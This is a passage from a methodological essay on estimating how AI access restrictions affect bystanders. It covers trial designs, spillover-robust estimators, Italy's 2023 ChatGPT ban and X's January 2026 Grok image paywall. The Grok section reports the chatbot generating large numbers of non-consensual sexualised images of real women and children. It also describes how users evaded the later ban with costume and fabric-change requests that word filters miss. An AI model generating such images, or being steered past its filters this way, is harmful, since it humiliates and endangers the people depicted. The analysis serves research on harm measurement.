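*N* is the number of bystanders, *E*ⱼ is bystander *j*'s exposure and *Y*ⱼ is the harm to her. The bracketed term equals 1 if her exposure is *d* and 0 otherwise, and πⱼ(*d*) is the probability that the lottery gives her exposure *d*. In the example, each of the 400 protected women in the first group counts twice and each of the 100 in the second counts eight times, so the estimate is (400 × 1 × 2 + 100 × 3 × 8) ÷ 1,600 = 2. The effect is this average minus the same average at another exposure.

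The design determines the probability of each exposure, so researchers don't have to guess it. When the formula is too complicated, they can rerun the lottery on a computer and count how often each exposure occurs. Aronow and Samii calculate that about 10,600 runs keep the resulting bias below 0.5% when the rarest exposure has a probability of 1 in 2,000.

Every bystander in the analysis must have some chance of each exposure. If one of the users linked to a bystander is a hospital security team that the developer would never restrict, she can't be in the group whose linked users are all restricted. The researcher has to leave her out, so the result applies only to the remaining bystanders.

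The weights also grow exponentially with the number of possible offenders. A fully protected bystander with 20 possible offenders would have a weight of more than a million, so a single case could dominate the estimate. Kurennoy notes that partial enrolment makes this worse. If a developer enrols a fifth of its users and restricts half of those, a bystander with three possible offenders has a 1 in 1,000 chance of full protection, compared with 1 in 8 if all users were enrolled.

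In *Design and Analysis of Bipartite Experiments under a Linear Exposure-Response Model*, Harshaw, Sävje and colleagues (2021) avoid relying on rare exposures by assuming that harm rises linearly with exposure. Their estimator uses every bystander's outcome, weighted by how far that bystander's exposure is above or below its expected value. It works if each user can reach only a small part of the population and each bystander can be reached by only a few users.

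When the straight line is wrong, a trial's estimate can depend heavily on the share of users it restricts. Restricting all four of Erin's possible offenders prevents seven images a month. In a large sample of women like her, a trial that restricts half the users would give an estimate of 6.5 images a month. A trial that restricts 10% would give about 2.1, because at low coverage a restricted user nearly always finds someone to make the image for him. Developers prefer small trials because they inconvenience few customers, but a small trial could lead them to conclude that a useful restriction is nearly worthless.

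Random assignment also creates less variation between bystanders when many users can reach each one. If each bystander can be reached by 100 equally important users, and a coin toss decides whether each user is restricted, about 95% of bystanders have between 40% and 60% of their users restricted. Harshaw and colleagues randomise users in clusters to get a wider spread. Cinelli and colleagues still consider the design of good bipartite experiments an open question.

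Bystanders exposed to the same offender are all affected by that offender's random assignment, so ordinary standard errors, which treat bystanders as independent, can be too small. *Neyman Jackknife* (2026) provides a conservative estimate, which tends to make intervals too wide rather than too narrow. The estimate still depends on a map of who can affect whom that includes everyone relevant.

### Who could run such a trial

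A developer can randomise access among its own accounts, but it rarely knows what happens to bystanders. Police forces, banks and schools know more about the harm but can't control access. A trial therefore needs the developer and at least one of these institutions to take part, and preferably an independent team to analyse the results, since the developer profits from access. X is unusual because it hosts both Grok and many of the images people make with it. A government could order a trial across many developers, which would make it harder for users to switch to another model, but it would depend on the developers to enforce the restrictions. Matching users to towns by their internet connection would be far from exact, but easier than checking their nationality, which Anthropic couldn't do in June 2026.

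Users can agree to take part, or at least learn of the trial from the terms of service, but bystanders can't, because nobody knows in advance whom a fraudster will write to. US rules for federally funded research let an ethics board waive consent if, among other conditions, the study poses no more than minimal risk and couldn't practicably go ahead without the waiver. These legal requirements are easy to meet, because the rules cover only people whom researchers interact with or hold identifiable private information about. Someone who appears only in her town's monthly fraud total may not count as a research subject, and a company that funds its own trial may fall outside the rules entirely.

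A better test is whether the trial puts any bystander in more danger than she would have faced without it. Adding a restriction in some towns to a model that is already open everywhere usually passes, unless the restriction also shuts out people who protect bystanders. Lifting a restriction in some towns fails if there is good reason to think the restriction protects people. Town councils, schools and victims' groups can't consent on each resident's behalf, but they can object, and they may know of risks that the researchers missed. An independent board should see the data as they arrive and stop the trial if harm in one group is clearly higher. Publishing the list of unrestricted towns in advance would tell offenders where to go, so researchers could register the list privately and publish it after the trial.

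### What nobody should randomise

Access to the most dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on power grids, should not be randomised. The people at risk haven't agreed to the experiment and can't withdraw from it, and the damage could be permanent.

Such a trial would also teach very little. If open access carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year, a one-year trial would almost certainly record none in either group, the same result as if the chance were zero. A catastrophe would also spread beyond the unrestricted group, since a pathogen or a shared attack tool would reach everyone. Developers can learn more, at far less risk, by testing how much a model helps with parts of a dangerous task, as the UK's AI Security Institute does for hacking on simulated networks.

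Some common harms also rule out a comparison group with unrestricted access. For example, no group should be given a tool known to make sexual images of schoolchildren. A trial in schools could instead compare two safeguards that both block such images, perhaps to find out which one leads fewer pupils to turn to "nudify" apps.

#### Waiting lists

Researchers can randomise access during shortages and planned delays without withholding anything that people would otherwise have had. Suppose 300 hospitals qualify for a defensive model and the developer can set up 100 each quarter. A lottery decides the order. In the first quarter, the researcher compares appointments cancelled because of intrusions at the 100 hospitals with the model and the 200 without it. In the second quarter, 200 hospitals have the model and 100 don't, and by the third every hospital has it. Hospitals under immediate threat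 can get access early, as long as the researcher leaves them out of the comparison.

When officials restored Mythos 5 to selected defenders in June 2026, they could have drawn lots among equally important applicants. This would have preserved the officials' priorities and produced a fair comparison, although that phase was too short to measure much.

A waiting-list trial among defenders estimates how much protection patients lose when their hospital lacks the model. It doesn't measure what attackers would do with access, because their access doesn't change. Spillovers can also bias the estimate. Attackers may turn to hospitals that are still waiting, which would exaggerate the model's benefit. Or the first hospitals to get the model may find flaws in software that all the hospitals use, and the repairs would protect the waiting hospitals too, making the model look less useful than it is.

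## Learning from restrictions that were not randomised

Developers and governments almost never restrict access to a model at random. Researchers therefore have to estimate what would have happened without the restriction, using either places that didn't have it or the same place's past. Spillovers can invalidate the first kind of estimate, because the restriction may also affect the places used for comparison. The second kind avoids this problem, but it can include the effects of anything else that changed at the same time.

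### Comparing changes in two places

Difference-in-differences takes the change in harm in a restricted place, A, and subtracts the change over the same period in an unrestricted place, B:

DiD = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before).

The method works even if City A always had more fraud than City B. It requires only that fraud would have changed by the same amount in both cities without the rule, that nobody reacted before the rule began, and that the rule did not affect City B.

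If the rule affected B, the estimate equals the effect on A minus the effect on B. In the earlier two-city example, that was −3 − 1.5 = −4.5 cases per 1,000. Checking that harm in the two cities moved in parallel before the rule doesn't reveal this error, because the rule affects B only once it starts.

The simplest repair is to drop nearby places and compare A only with distant ones. This can rescue the estimate for A, but it throws away the displaced harm that the net effect has to include. Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini (2026), in *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals*, set out a version that keeps the neighbours and sorts them into rings by distance:

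*Y*ᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + β*D*ᵢ*P*ₜ + Σᵣ δᵣ*R*ᵢᵣ*P*ₜ + εᵢₜ.

Here *Y*ᵢₜ is harm in place *i* in month *t*, αᵢ accounts for lasting differences between places, λₜ accounts for changes common to all places, and εᵢₜ is random error. *D*ᵢ is 1 for restricted places, *P*ₜ is 1 once the rule is in force, and *R*ᵢᵣ is 1 for unrestricted places in ring *r*. The coefficient β is the effect on restricted places and δᵣ is the effect on ring *r*, both measured against the places beyond the last ring.

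Here is an invented example.

| Towns | Bystanders | Change in harm per 1,000 | Change relative to distant towns | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 100,000 | −2.5 | −3.0 | −300 |
| Near | 50,000 | +2.0 | +1.5 | +75 |
| Further away | 100,000 | +1.0 | +0.5 | +50 |
| Distant | 150,000 | +0.5 | 0 (assumed) | 0 |

The rule seems to have prevented a net 175 cases. But if harm would have stayed level everywhere without the rule, and the rise of 0.5 in the distant towns was also displaced fraud, then the true changes are those in the third column, which add up to 25 more cases. The sign of the net effect therefore depends on whether the rule affected the distant towns, which the researcher chose because they seemed unaffected.

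If the rings are too narrow, the comparison group will include affected places, but widening them too far leaves few places to compare with. For online fraud, the rings could be defined by language instead of distance.

### Blending several places

Sometimes no single place resembles the restricted one. Synthetic control, which Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used for deepfake forums, builds a comparison from a weighted mix:

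synthetic A in month *t* = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*Y*ⱼₜ.

The weights *w*ⱼ are usually zero or positive and add up to 1. The researcher chooses them so that the mix tracks A closely before the rule.

If the rule also changes harm in the places in the mix, the later gap between A and the mix equals the effect on A minus the weighted average of the effects on those places. A place that closely resembles A tends to get a large weight, and it may also be where A's offenders go next. Dropping that place removes the bias from its spillover, but the remaining places may track A poorly.

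Another repair is to keep the affected place and solve for both effects at once, as in the inclusive synthetic control method that Roberta Di Stefano and Giovanni Mellace proposed in 2024. Suppose synthetic A is 60% B and 40% C, and C is unaffected. If the rule lowers harm in A by 3 and raises it in B by 1.5, A's gap is −3 − 0.6 × 1.5 = −3.9. The researcher then builds a synthetic B, half from A and half from C, and finds a gap of 1.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 3. That gives two equations:

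τ_A − 0.6τ_B = −3.9 and τ_B − 0.5τ_A = 3.

Their solution is τ_A = −3 and τ_B = 1.5, the true effects. It is right only if C really is unaffected.

### Forecasting from a place's own past

An interrupted time series needs no comparison place. The usual version fits a line to harm before the rule and lets both its level and its slope change when the rule starts, at time *T*₀:

*Y*ₜ = *b*₀ + *b*₁*t* + *b*₂*P*ₜ + *b*₃(*t* − *T*₀)*P*ₜ + *e*ₜ.

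The immediate jump is *b*₂ and the change in slope is *b*₃. A more flexible version trains a forecasting model only on data from before the rule, predicts the harm each place would have had without the rule, and subtracts that prediction from the observed harm.

Displaced harm can't affect a forecast made from data collected before the restriction. If a researcher forecasts harm in every place it could reach and adds up the differences between observed and forecast harm, the total estimates the restriction's net effect, even if she doesn't know which places offenders moved to. However, the total also includes the effects of anything else that happened in the same week, such as a bank holiday, a new police reporting system or the release of a better image generator. Forecasts also become less accurate the further ahead they go.

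Celli and colleagues compare the two approaches. The table gives their conclusions about what each can estimate if its other assumptions hold.

| Unrestricted places that the rule affects | Difference-in-differences | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Some, and the researcher knows which | Effects on restricted places and on their neighbours, and the net effect | The same |
| Some, but the researcher doesn't know which | None of these | Effect on restricted places, and the net effect |
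| All of them | None of these | Average effects on restricted and on other places, and the net effect |

They also simulated a policy in 200 of 3,109 US counties, with spillovers into every county bordering one of them. The true average effect over all counties was 0.77. Difference-in-differences estimated this almost exactly when the researcher knew which counties the spillovers reached. When she looked for spillovers only in counties whose centres were within 30 kilometres of a treated county's centre, she missed 826 of the 928 affected counties on average and estimated less than half the effect.

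The forecasts were close to right on average in both cases, but individual estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.55, compared with 0.02 for difference-in-differences with the right map. The simulation included random shocks that hit all counties in the same period. Difference-in-differences subtracts these shocks, but a forecast can't account for them, and adding more counties doesn't average them out.

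#### Car theft in Buenos Aires

With real data, the two methods can give different answers about whether a policy did good or harm. After the bombing of a Jewish centre in Buenos Aires in July 1994, the government posted police outside Jewish and Muslim institutions. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky found that car theft fell by about 75% on the protected blocks, with no appreciable effect one or two blocks away, though they could not rule out that thieves had moved elsewhere.

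Celli and colleagues reanalysed the 876 blocks with both methods. The table shows their estimates for August, the first full month of protection, in car thefts per block. An asterisk marks estimates that differ from zero at the 5% level.

| Blocks | Number | Difference-in-differences | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 37 | −0.035 | −0.049 |
| One block away | 161 | −0.085* | −0.035* |
| Two blocks away | 226 | +0.023 | +0.064* |
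| More than two blocks away | 452 | 0 (assumed) | +0.041* |
| All | 876 | −0.011 | +0.029* |

The first method gives a fall of about ten stolen cars across the area, which could be due to chance, while the second gives a rise of about 25.

Most of the disagreement between the two methods comes from the 452 distant blocks. Difference-in-differences assumes that the police did not affect these blocks, while the forecast method counts an extra 0.041 thefts per block there as displacement. Subtracting 0.041 from the forecast figures for blocks one and two away gives −0.076 and +0.023, close to the difference-in-differences results. The choice between the methods therefore depends on whether thieves moved to the distant blocks or car theft was rising anyway.

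The data begin in April 1994, so the forecasting model was fitted to less than four months of data, none of it from August. Celli and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume stable conditions over so short a period, and a check on the last month before the policy showed little sign of a problem. But a seasonal rise in theft would look the same as displacement. The result is a good reason to doubt that the distant blocks were unaffected, but weak evidence that the police presence increased theft overall.

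### Cut-offs

Some rules restrict everyone on one side of a line, such as users under 18 or accounts with a risk score of 80 or more. People just above and just below the line should be nearly alike, so a jump in outcomes at the line estimates the rule's effect on them. Economists call this a regression discontinuity:

effect at the cut-off = average outcome just above *c* − average outcome just below *c*.

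This works well for what users lose. If a developer checks identity documents and reserves image editing for adults, a researcher can compare users who have just turned 18 with users who are about to. (If users merely type in a birthday, many 17-year-olds will have access too, and the jump will be small.)

When a risk score or an age limit decides who can use a model, a bystander falls on neither side of the cutoff. She has no risk score, and her own age doesn't determine who can make fake images of her. A boy about to turn 18 and a boy who has just turned 18 may both be in her class, and her risk depends on both because either could make the images.

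A researcher could instead count the images that users on each side of the age limit make. But people close to the limit are often friends, and if those without access borrowed it, the rule would again seem to prevent more than it does.

Counting harm by offender is more useful when access depends on a risk score, because two users with scores of 79 and 80 probably don't know each other. If police or victim records show how much harm users just on either side of the threshold of 80 do with any tool, and the two groups have separate victims, the jump in harm at 80 estimates how much the developer would reduce harm by lowering the threshold slightly. It provides little information about users who score 99, who may do most of the harm.

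Cut-offs identify effects on bystanders when they sort whole communities. If a government restricted a model only in school districts with more than 10,000 pupils, a researcher could compare rates of fake images of pupils in districts just above and just below that size. Few AI restrictions work like this. With a good map of who could harm whom, she could also treat the near-random bans around a score of 80 as an unplanned bipartite experiment, since some bystanders would have more of their possible offenders just over the cut-off than others.

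### Instruments

An instrument is something that changes access but can affect the outcome only through access. Suppose a developer introduces identity checks first in regions where its verification contractor already has offices. If the location of those offices has nothing else to do with fraud, the researcher can divide the difference in harm between the two kinds of region by the difference in coverage:

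effect per unit of coverage = (harm with early checks − harm without) ÷ (coverage with early checks − coverage without).

With 8.2 cases per 1,000 at 40% coverage and 10 per 1,000 at 10%, the estimate is −1.8 ÷ 0.3 = −6 cases per 1,000. Treating this as the effect of restricting everyone assumes that harm changes linearly with coverage, which would be badly wrong for a bystander like Erin. The instrument also has to vary between communities that don't affect each other, as access does in a cluster trial.

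Individual-level instruments are much harder to use when people affect one another, because offering treatment to one person can change a friend's treatment and outcome. Nibbering and Oosterveen (2025), in *Policy-relevant causal effect estimation using instrumental variables with interference*, handle this for small groups whose members the researcher knows, such as siblings or roommates. They assume that assigning one person to treatment never makes that person or their peers less likely to get it, and that if the assignment doesn't change the person's own treatment, it doesn't change their peers' treatment either.

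One of their categories, the "group complier", fits borrowed access. A group complier receives the treatment only if he and his peer are both assigned to it. If the treatment is losing the ability to make images, Ben is a group complier, because he can use Carl's account until Carl is restricted too.

Nibbering and Oosterveen obtain only a range for each effect, even with further assumptions about how treatment affects the people who get it. One range is for the effect of a person's own treatment and the other is for the spillover from peers. Only the spillover range is relevant to a bystander. The method might work for image abuse among a few classmates, but not for mass fraud, where there is no small, known group to apply it to.

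### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in 2023 is the AI restriction that economists have studied most closely with these methods. That March, a security flaw exposed some ChatGPT users' chat histories and personal information to other users. On 30 March, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. It saw no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train the model.

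The authority's president issued the order alone as an urgent measure, and the authority later ratified it, according to Garante privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that OpenAI responded by blocking users in Italy, so here too the company decided how the restriction worked in practice. The authority gave OpenAI until 30 April to comply, according to Garante privacy's press release *ChatGPT* (2023). Access returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had added an age check to exclude children under 13 and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

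The ban was useful to researchers because it came without warning and for reasons unrelated to the outcomes they wanted to study, and because ChatGPT remained available in neighbouring countries.

#### What happened to programmers

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared 1,786 users of the code-hosting site GitHub in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. In the first two business days of the ban, the chance that an Italian user released software on a given day fell by 0.012 relative to the others, from an average of 0.024. They detected no effect over the next three business days.

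The fall of a half is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.002 to 0.022, and the result applies only to users who listed an employer or other organisation. It was also the only significant effect of the eight tested for those two days (four measures of activity in each of two groups of users).

A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which studied more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison. They found no significant overall effect on output in the first four working days, though Italians closed fewer reported issues. Among users with newer accounts, the chance of producing any output on a given day rose by almost 10%, perhaps because ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that took time to fix.

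*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks and found that the ban cut Italian users' productivity, measured by number of contributions, by 6.4%. Among the newest quarter of users, productivity fell by 15.2%.

Bonabi and colleagues study the longer period, which matters because software takes weeks to write. But their week-by-week estimates leave some doubt about whether the ban caused the effect they report. Seven and eight weeks before the ban, Italian productivity relative to the other countries was about 6% higher than it was just before the ban. That difference isn't statistically significant, but it is as large as the reported effect. The recovery after 28 April makes a steady Italian decline a less likely explanation.

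Spillovers could also have biased all three studies, because programmers in different countries work on the same projects. A French developer who had to wait for an Italian colleague would also have produced less, so the comparison would understate the loss, while one who took over the Italian's work would have produced more, so it would overstate the loss. As a check, the 2024 paper compares Italians with other Europeans on the same project. This makes the work more alike but also makes spillovers more likely.

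Share prices give another measure of the cost of Italy's ChatGPT ban. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that Italian firms whose work relied more on tasks ChatGPT could do lost about 9% of their value relative to less exposed firms. They also found a wider gap between buying and selling prices for Italian shares. Everyone who trades these shares pays that gap, including people who have never used ChatGPT, so this is the closest the Italian research comes to measuring an effect on non-users. However, the ban caused this effect rather than preventing it.

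#### Users who kept access

Many Italians bypassed the block. On the first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, rose by 52 percentage points on Google's relative scale. Over the week, the number of people using hard-to-block connections to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about a tenth.

These users count as restricted in the data although they kept access, which pulls the estimate towards zero. The standard correction is

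effect of losing access = estimated effect ÷ share who really lost it.

If a fifth of Italian users had kept access, Bonabi and colleagues' estimated fall of 6.4% would become 6.4 ÷ 0.8 = 8%. They did not make this correction because they didn't know the share. They reran the analysis on the first week alone, when they expected few people to have found a workaround, and got a fall of 8.7%. But searches for VPNs jumped on the first working day, so many users probably had access even in that week.

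The correction also assumes that the ban did not affect people who kept access, although setting up a VPN takes time. For bystanders, the correction can fail. If a rule removes access for a random 75% of users, it prevents 3.9 images of Erin a month. Dividing by 0.75 gives 5.2, but removing access for all users would prevent seven.

Switching to another product would also weaken the estimate, but the studies differ on whether users could switch. According to the 2024 paper, Claude and Google's Bard remained available in Italy. Bonabi and colleagues say that neither had launched there, and Bertomeu and colleagues agree that Bard did not reach Europe until July. GitHub's paid coding assistant, Copilot, remained available.

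Scientists also get around permanent blocks. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, searched scientific preprints for words that early versions of ChatGPT overused, such as "delve". They found that by August 2023 use of ChatGPT was 7.7% higher in countries where OpenAI blocks it, including China and Russia, than elsewhere. The blocks may still have reduced use, since scientists who write in a second language have more reason to want help and might have used ChatGPT even more without a block.

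#### What a study of bystanders would have needed

Apart from the share prices, these studies measure what users did with or without ChatGPT. None of them counts frauds, intrusions or fake images.

To study the ban's effect on fraud, a researcher would have needed counts by the victim's country and language for Italy and several other countries, starting at least a year earlier to allow for Easter. Monthly counts would have been enough, because the ban covered almost exactly the month of April. She would also have needed to know roughly where the offenders were, because the ban restricted only people in Italy, and those defrauding Italians may have been elsewhere. OpenAI could have helped by reporting what share of the Italian-language scam messages it detected before the ban came from accounts in Italy. If that share was small, fraud against Italians was the wrong outcome to study.

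Crowding would have been easier to study, and the data were already public. If Italians sent fewer contributions to GitHub projects during the ban, contributors elsewhere might have waited less time for a review. For each project *j*, let *W*ⱼₜ be the average wait in week *t* for contributors outside Italy, and *E*ⱼ the share of contributors who were in Italy before the ban. The model would be

*W*ⱼₜ = αⱼ + λₜ + θ*E*ⱼ*P*ₜ + εⱼₜ,

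where θ measures how much more the wait changed on projects that relied more on Italians. Contributors outside Italy never lost access themselves, so any effect on them would have to come through other people. The researcher would need to leave out projects with Italian reviewers, who might have become slower without ChatGPT. ChatGPT was also only four months old when the ban began, so it may not yet have added enough contributions for its absence to shorten anyone's wait.

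## The Grok image paywall of January 2026, worked through

In January 2026, X stopped free users from generating images by tagging Grok in a public post. Many of them had been tagging the chatbot under photographs of women and asking it to undress the women. This paywall is the closest real case to the restrictions discussed so far, because some users lost access, others kept it, and the people harmed were those in the pictures.

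### What X restricted

Elon Musk, whose company xAI owns X and makes Grok, announced on 29 December 2025 that users could edit any image on X with one click, according to Red Hot Cyber. On 31 December he shared a picture Grok had made of himself in a bikini, and requests to undress other people surged. X introduced the paywall on the night of 8–9 January.

The paywall covered only one route to Grok's image generator. Gold reported in *After ‘Digital Undressing’ Criticism, Elon Musk’s Grok Limits Some Image Generation* that free users could no longer generate images by tagging Grok in a post, but that anyone could still use the "edit image" button on pictures on X, or Grok's own app and website, for free. The website did not require a login, according to *Grok’d*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience.

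On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing for anyone on X, including subscribers (Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026)). X also blocked the generation of such images in countries where they are illegal, according to DW. The app and website stayed open. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok altogether.

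The effect of the paywall can therefore be defined as how many more or fewer people are shown without their consent in new sexualised images, made by any route, between 9 and 13 January if free users lose public replies than if they keep them. The window ends on 13 January because later figures would combine the effects of the paywall and the ban on revealing edits.

### Counting the images

Nobody has published that number, but several groups counted images. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, used data from an analytics company that collects posts on X. Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's picture and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. The reporters ran two AI models over 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find women and one to judge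 whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated at least 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 11 days that began on 29 December. Its AI tool classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million of the 4.6 million images posted, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sampling error on the 65% is less than one percentage point. The Center's estimate of 23,338 sexualised images of children is less precise because it is based on 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives it a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

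Much of the gap between 41% and 65% probably comes from different definitions. The Center counted men and children as well as women, and it included anyone in swimwear. It did not look at what users had asked for, so its total mixes edited photographs of real people with pictures of people who don't exist, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out.

Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted Grok's images over 24 hours in the week of 5 January and found about 6,700 an hour that were sexually suggestive or "nudifying" (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026)). These made up 85% of Grok's output, so the total was about 7,900 an hour. The Gentle Light's *X restricts Grok image generation to paid users after backlash*, an unsigned news summary, also attributes to her a count of roughly 1,500 harmful images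 an hour after the paywall, or about 60% of output. The summary gives no date or method for this count, so the figure is unconfirmed.

Converting all these counts to hourly rates makes them easier to compare.

| Period | Who counted | All images per hour | Sexualised images per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–30 December | Conger and colleagues | 1,440 | Not measured |
| 31 December–8 January | Conger and colleagues | 20,400 | At least 8,300, women only |
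| 11 days from 29 December | Center for Countering Digital Hate | 17,400 | 11,400 |
| One day in the week of 5 January | Oh | 7,900 | 6,700 |
| After the paywall (unconfirmed) | Attributed to Oh | 2,500 | 1,500 |

Oh's total for a day in the middle of the surge is well under half the average that Conger and colleagues found. She may have picked a quiet day, or her method may have missed many images. Other tallies from the same week are lower still, because they count requests found by hand or by keyword. Reuters found 102 requests for bikini edits in ten minutes on 2 January, according to DW, and CIR collected 1,625 abusive requests in one hour on 7 January. Taking a "before" figure from one of these sources and an "after" figure from another could show a rise or a fall, depending on which sources were used.

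### How the answer depends on the baseline

Public abuse fell steeply from its peak. Conger and colleagues report that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images. If both of Oh's figures are right, sexualised images fell by 78%.

The best evidence for a fall comes from AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that measured the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire before and after the paywall. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) put the share at 53% of 20,000 images collected between 25 December and 1 January. *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026) put it below 10% by 13–14 January. Unless total output grew, the number of such images must have fallen by more than 80%.

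Grok may have posted more images, including sexualised ones, after the paywall than in late December. It posted about 1,440 images of all kinds an hour before the surge and an unconfirmed 2,500 an hour after the paywall, a rise of 73%. Even if every image before the surge had been sexualised, that rate would be slightly below the 1,500 sexualised images an hour attributed to Oh for the period after the paywall. However, the 1,440 and 2,500 figures come from different sources, whose estimates of the surge differ by a factor of 2.6. If Oh's method misses images, the true rise was larger than 73%.

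The effect of the paywall depends on what would have happened after 9 January without it, which neither baseline measures. Suppose there were 8,000 sexualised images an hour just before the paywall and 1,500 an hour a week later. If the rate would otherwise have stayed at 8,000, the paywall prevented 6,500 images an hour. If the rate would have halved anyway, it prevented 2,500, and if the rate would have fallen to 1,500 anyway, it prevented none. The December baseline is useful for judging whether people on X were better off with the new editing tool and a paywall than they had been before Musk promoted the tool.

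### The abuse that continued

Fontana and colleagues studied Grok after both of X's measures were in place. X had refused their request for data in late 2025, so they used ten accounts of their own to check Grok's public replies at random times each day. They collected about 60,000 conversations a day in February and March.

Of just over 2 million conversations, 51,477 contained an image from Grok, and the images were still available in 50,041 of those. An open-weight model that can process text and images flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for a sexualised image of a real person and received one. To limit how many people had to see the images, a single team member reviewed all 2,643 conversations by hand, confirming 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations with available images. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Excluding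 those cases lowers the share to 2.94%.

The true share could be higher. Fontana and colleagues think the model missed few cases, because it caught nearly all of them in a test on 200 conversations. But the model had flagged half of the test conversations, compared with about 5% of the full set. If one in 100 unflagged conversations was a real case, that would add about 470 cases and raise the share to 4%. Another 1,436 conversations had missing images, some of which X may have removed for being abusive. If all of them were, the share would be 5.8%.

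Their estimate that 22.7% of targets were private individuals is less reliable than the overall share. When two of the researchers checked a sample, the model had assigned the right public role to only 52% of targets. It often confused private individuals with content creators.

Users seem to have worked around the ban on revealing edits. Within days, Conger and colleagues noticed that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece bathing suits. By February and March, only 5.2% of the confirmed cases involved requests for swimwear, while 28.4% involved a particular costume, such as a bunny outfit, and 14.7% a change of material, such as making a dress transparent. Many of these requests look harmless without the photograph they refer to, so a filter that checks only for forbidden words would miss them.

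#### Why 3% is not an effect

Fontana and colleagues have no figure from before the paywall, so they cannot tell whether abuse rose, fell or stayed the same.

We can't fill in the missing number with the Center for Countering Digital Hate's 65% and conclude that abuse fell to 3% of images, because the two figures are based on different definitions. The Center counted any image of a person in swimwear, while Fontana and colleagues counted only cases where a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person. Many of the images in the 65% would not have met the stricter definition.

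The share of images that are abusive can also fall while the number of victims, and the harm to them, stays the same. If Grok makes 20,000 images in a week and 10,000 are abusive, the share is 50%. If Grok then becomes popular for cartoons and holiday cards and makes 330,000 images in a week, with 10,000 still abusive, the share falls to about 3%.

#### A few accounts

The study is much more informative about who was responsible. It includes 19,998 people who asked Grok for an image, of whom 839 had at least one confirmed case. Of those 839, the 170 with more than one accounted for 857 cases, 56.2% of the total, and the nine most active for 309, about a fifth.

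If X had banned each user immediately after their first confirmed case, it would have prevented at most 687 cases, or 45% of all the cases in the study. That is the 857 cases from the 170 repeat requesters, minus the first case from each. The other 839 cases in the study were first cases, which no ban based on past behaviour can prevent. The number prevented could have been lower than 687, because banned users could have opened new accounts.

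The sample probably understates how much repeat users matter. It contains only some of Grok's public conversations, so someone who made ten such images could easily appear in it just once and look like a one-time offender. On the other hand, the nine most active accounts were identified in hindsight, and a developer choosing nine accounts to ban in advance would prevent fewer images.

### Other explanations for the fall

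X imposed the paywall when abuse was at or near its worst, during a craze started by a celebrity. Extreme levels tend to fall back and crazes fade, so abuse might have declined without the paywall. An interrupted time series analysis would need a reliable trend to project forward, but the surge had lasted only nine days, which was too short to predict even the tenth.

Several other things changed in the same week. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and the European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents on Grok. Musk warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X may also have begun to filter requests before it announced the ban on revealing edits. In the AI Forensics figures, the sexualised share of images fell from about half to under 10%. A paywall that excludes people regardless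 of what they ask for would reduce the number of images but not that share, so the drop suggests that a filter or fading interest also contributed, unless free users had asked for such images far more often than subscribers did.

The public count also excludes images made by anyone who moved to the "edit image" button, the app or the website. Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026) reports that AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok on 19 January and found that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. The share reported a few days earlier was below 10%, so the two figures probably don't both describe public replies. AI Forensics had also found that the app and website could produce far more explicit images than Grok did on X.

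Moving an image out of public view changes the harm but doesn't necessarily end it. A picture that Grok posts under a woman's photograph humiliates her in front of her followers. If a man makes the same picture in the app and keeps it to himself, she may never know, but if he sends it to her colleagues, she may be worse off than if Grok had posted it publicly.

Finally, there was no comparison group, because the paywall applied to free users everywhere on the same night, and both free users and subscribers could target any woman with a photograph on X.

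### The argument over the paywall

According to DW, xAI's reason for the paywall was to prevent anonymous users from abusing the tool. That rationale depends on two effects: fewer people can make images because most don't subscribe, and subscribers may behave better because X has their payment details.

Critics attacked the paywall mainly on moral grounds. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said it turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service". Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, accepted that the paywall might "marginally reduce volume and improve traceability" but called it "the monetisation of abuse". X could profit from harm even if the paywall reduced it, so this objection would not depend on whether a study found that harm had fallen.

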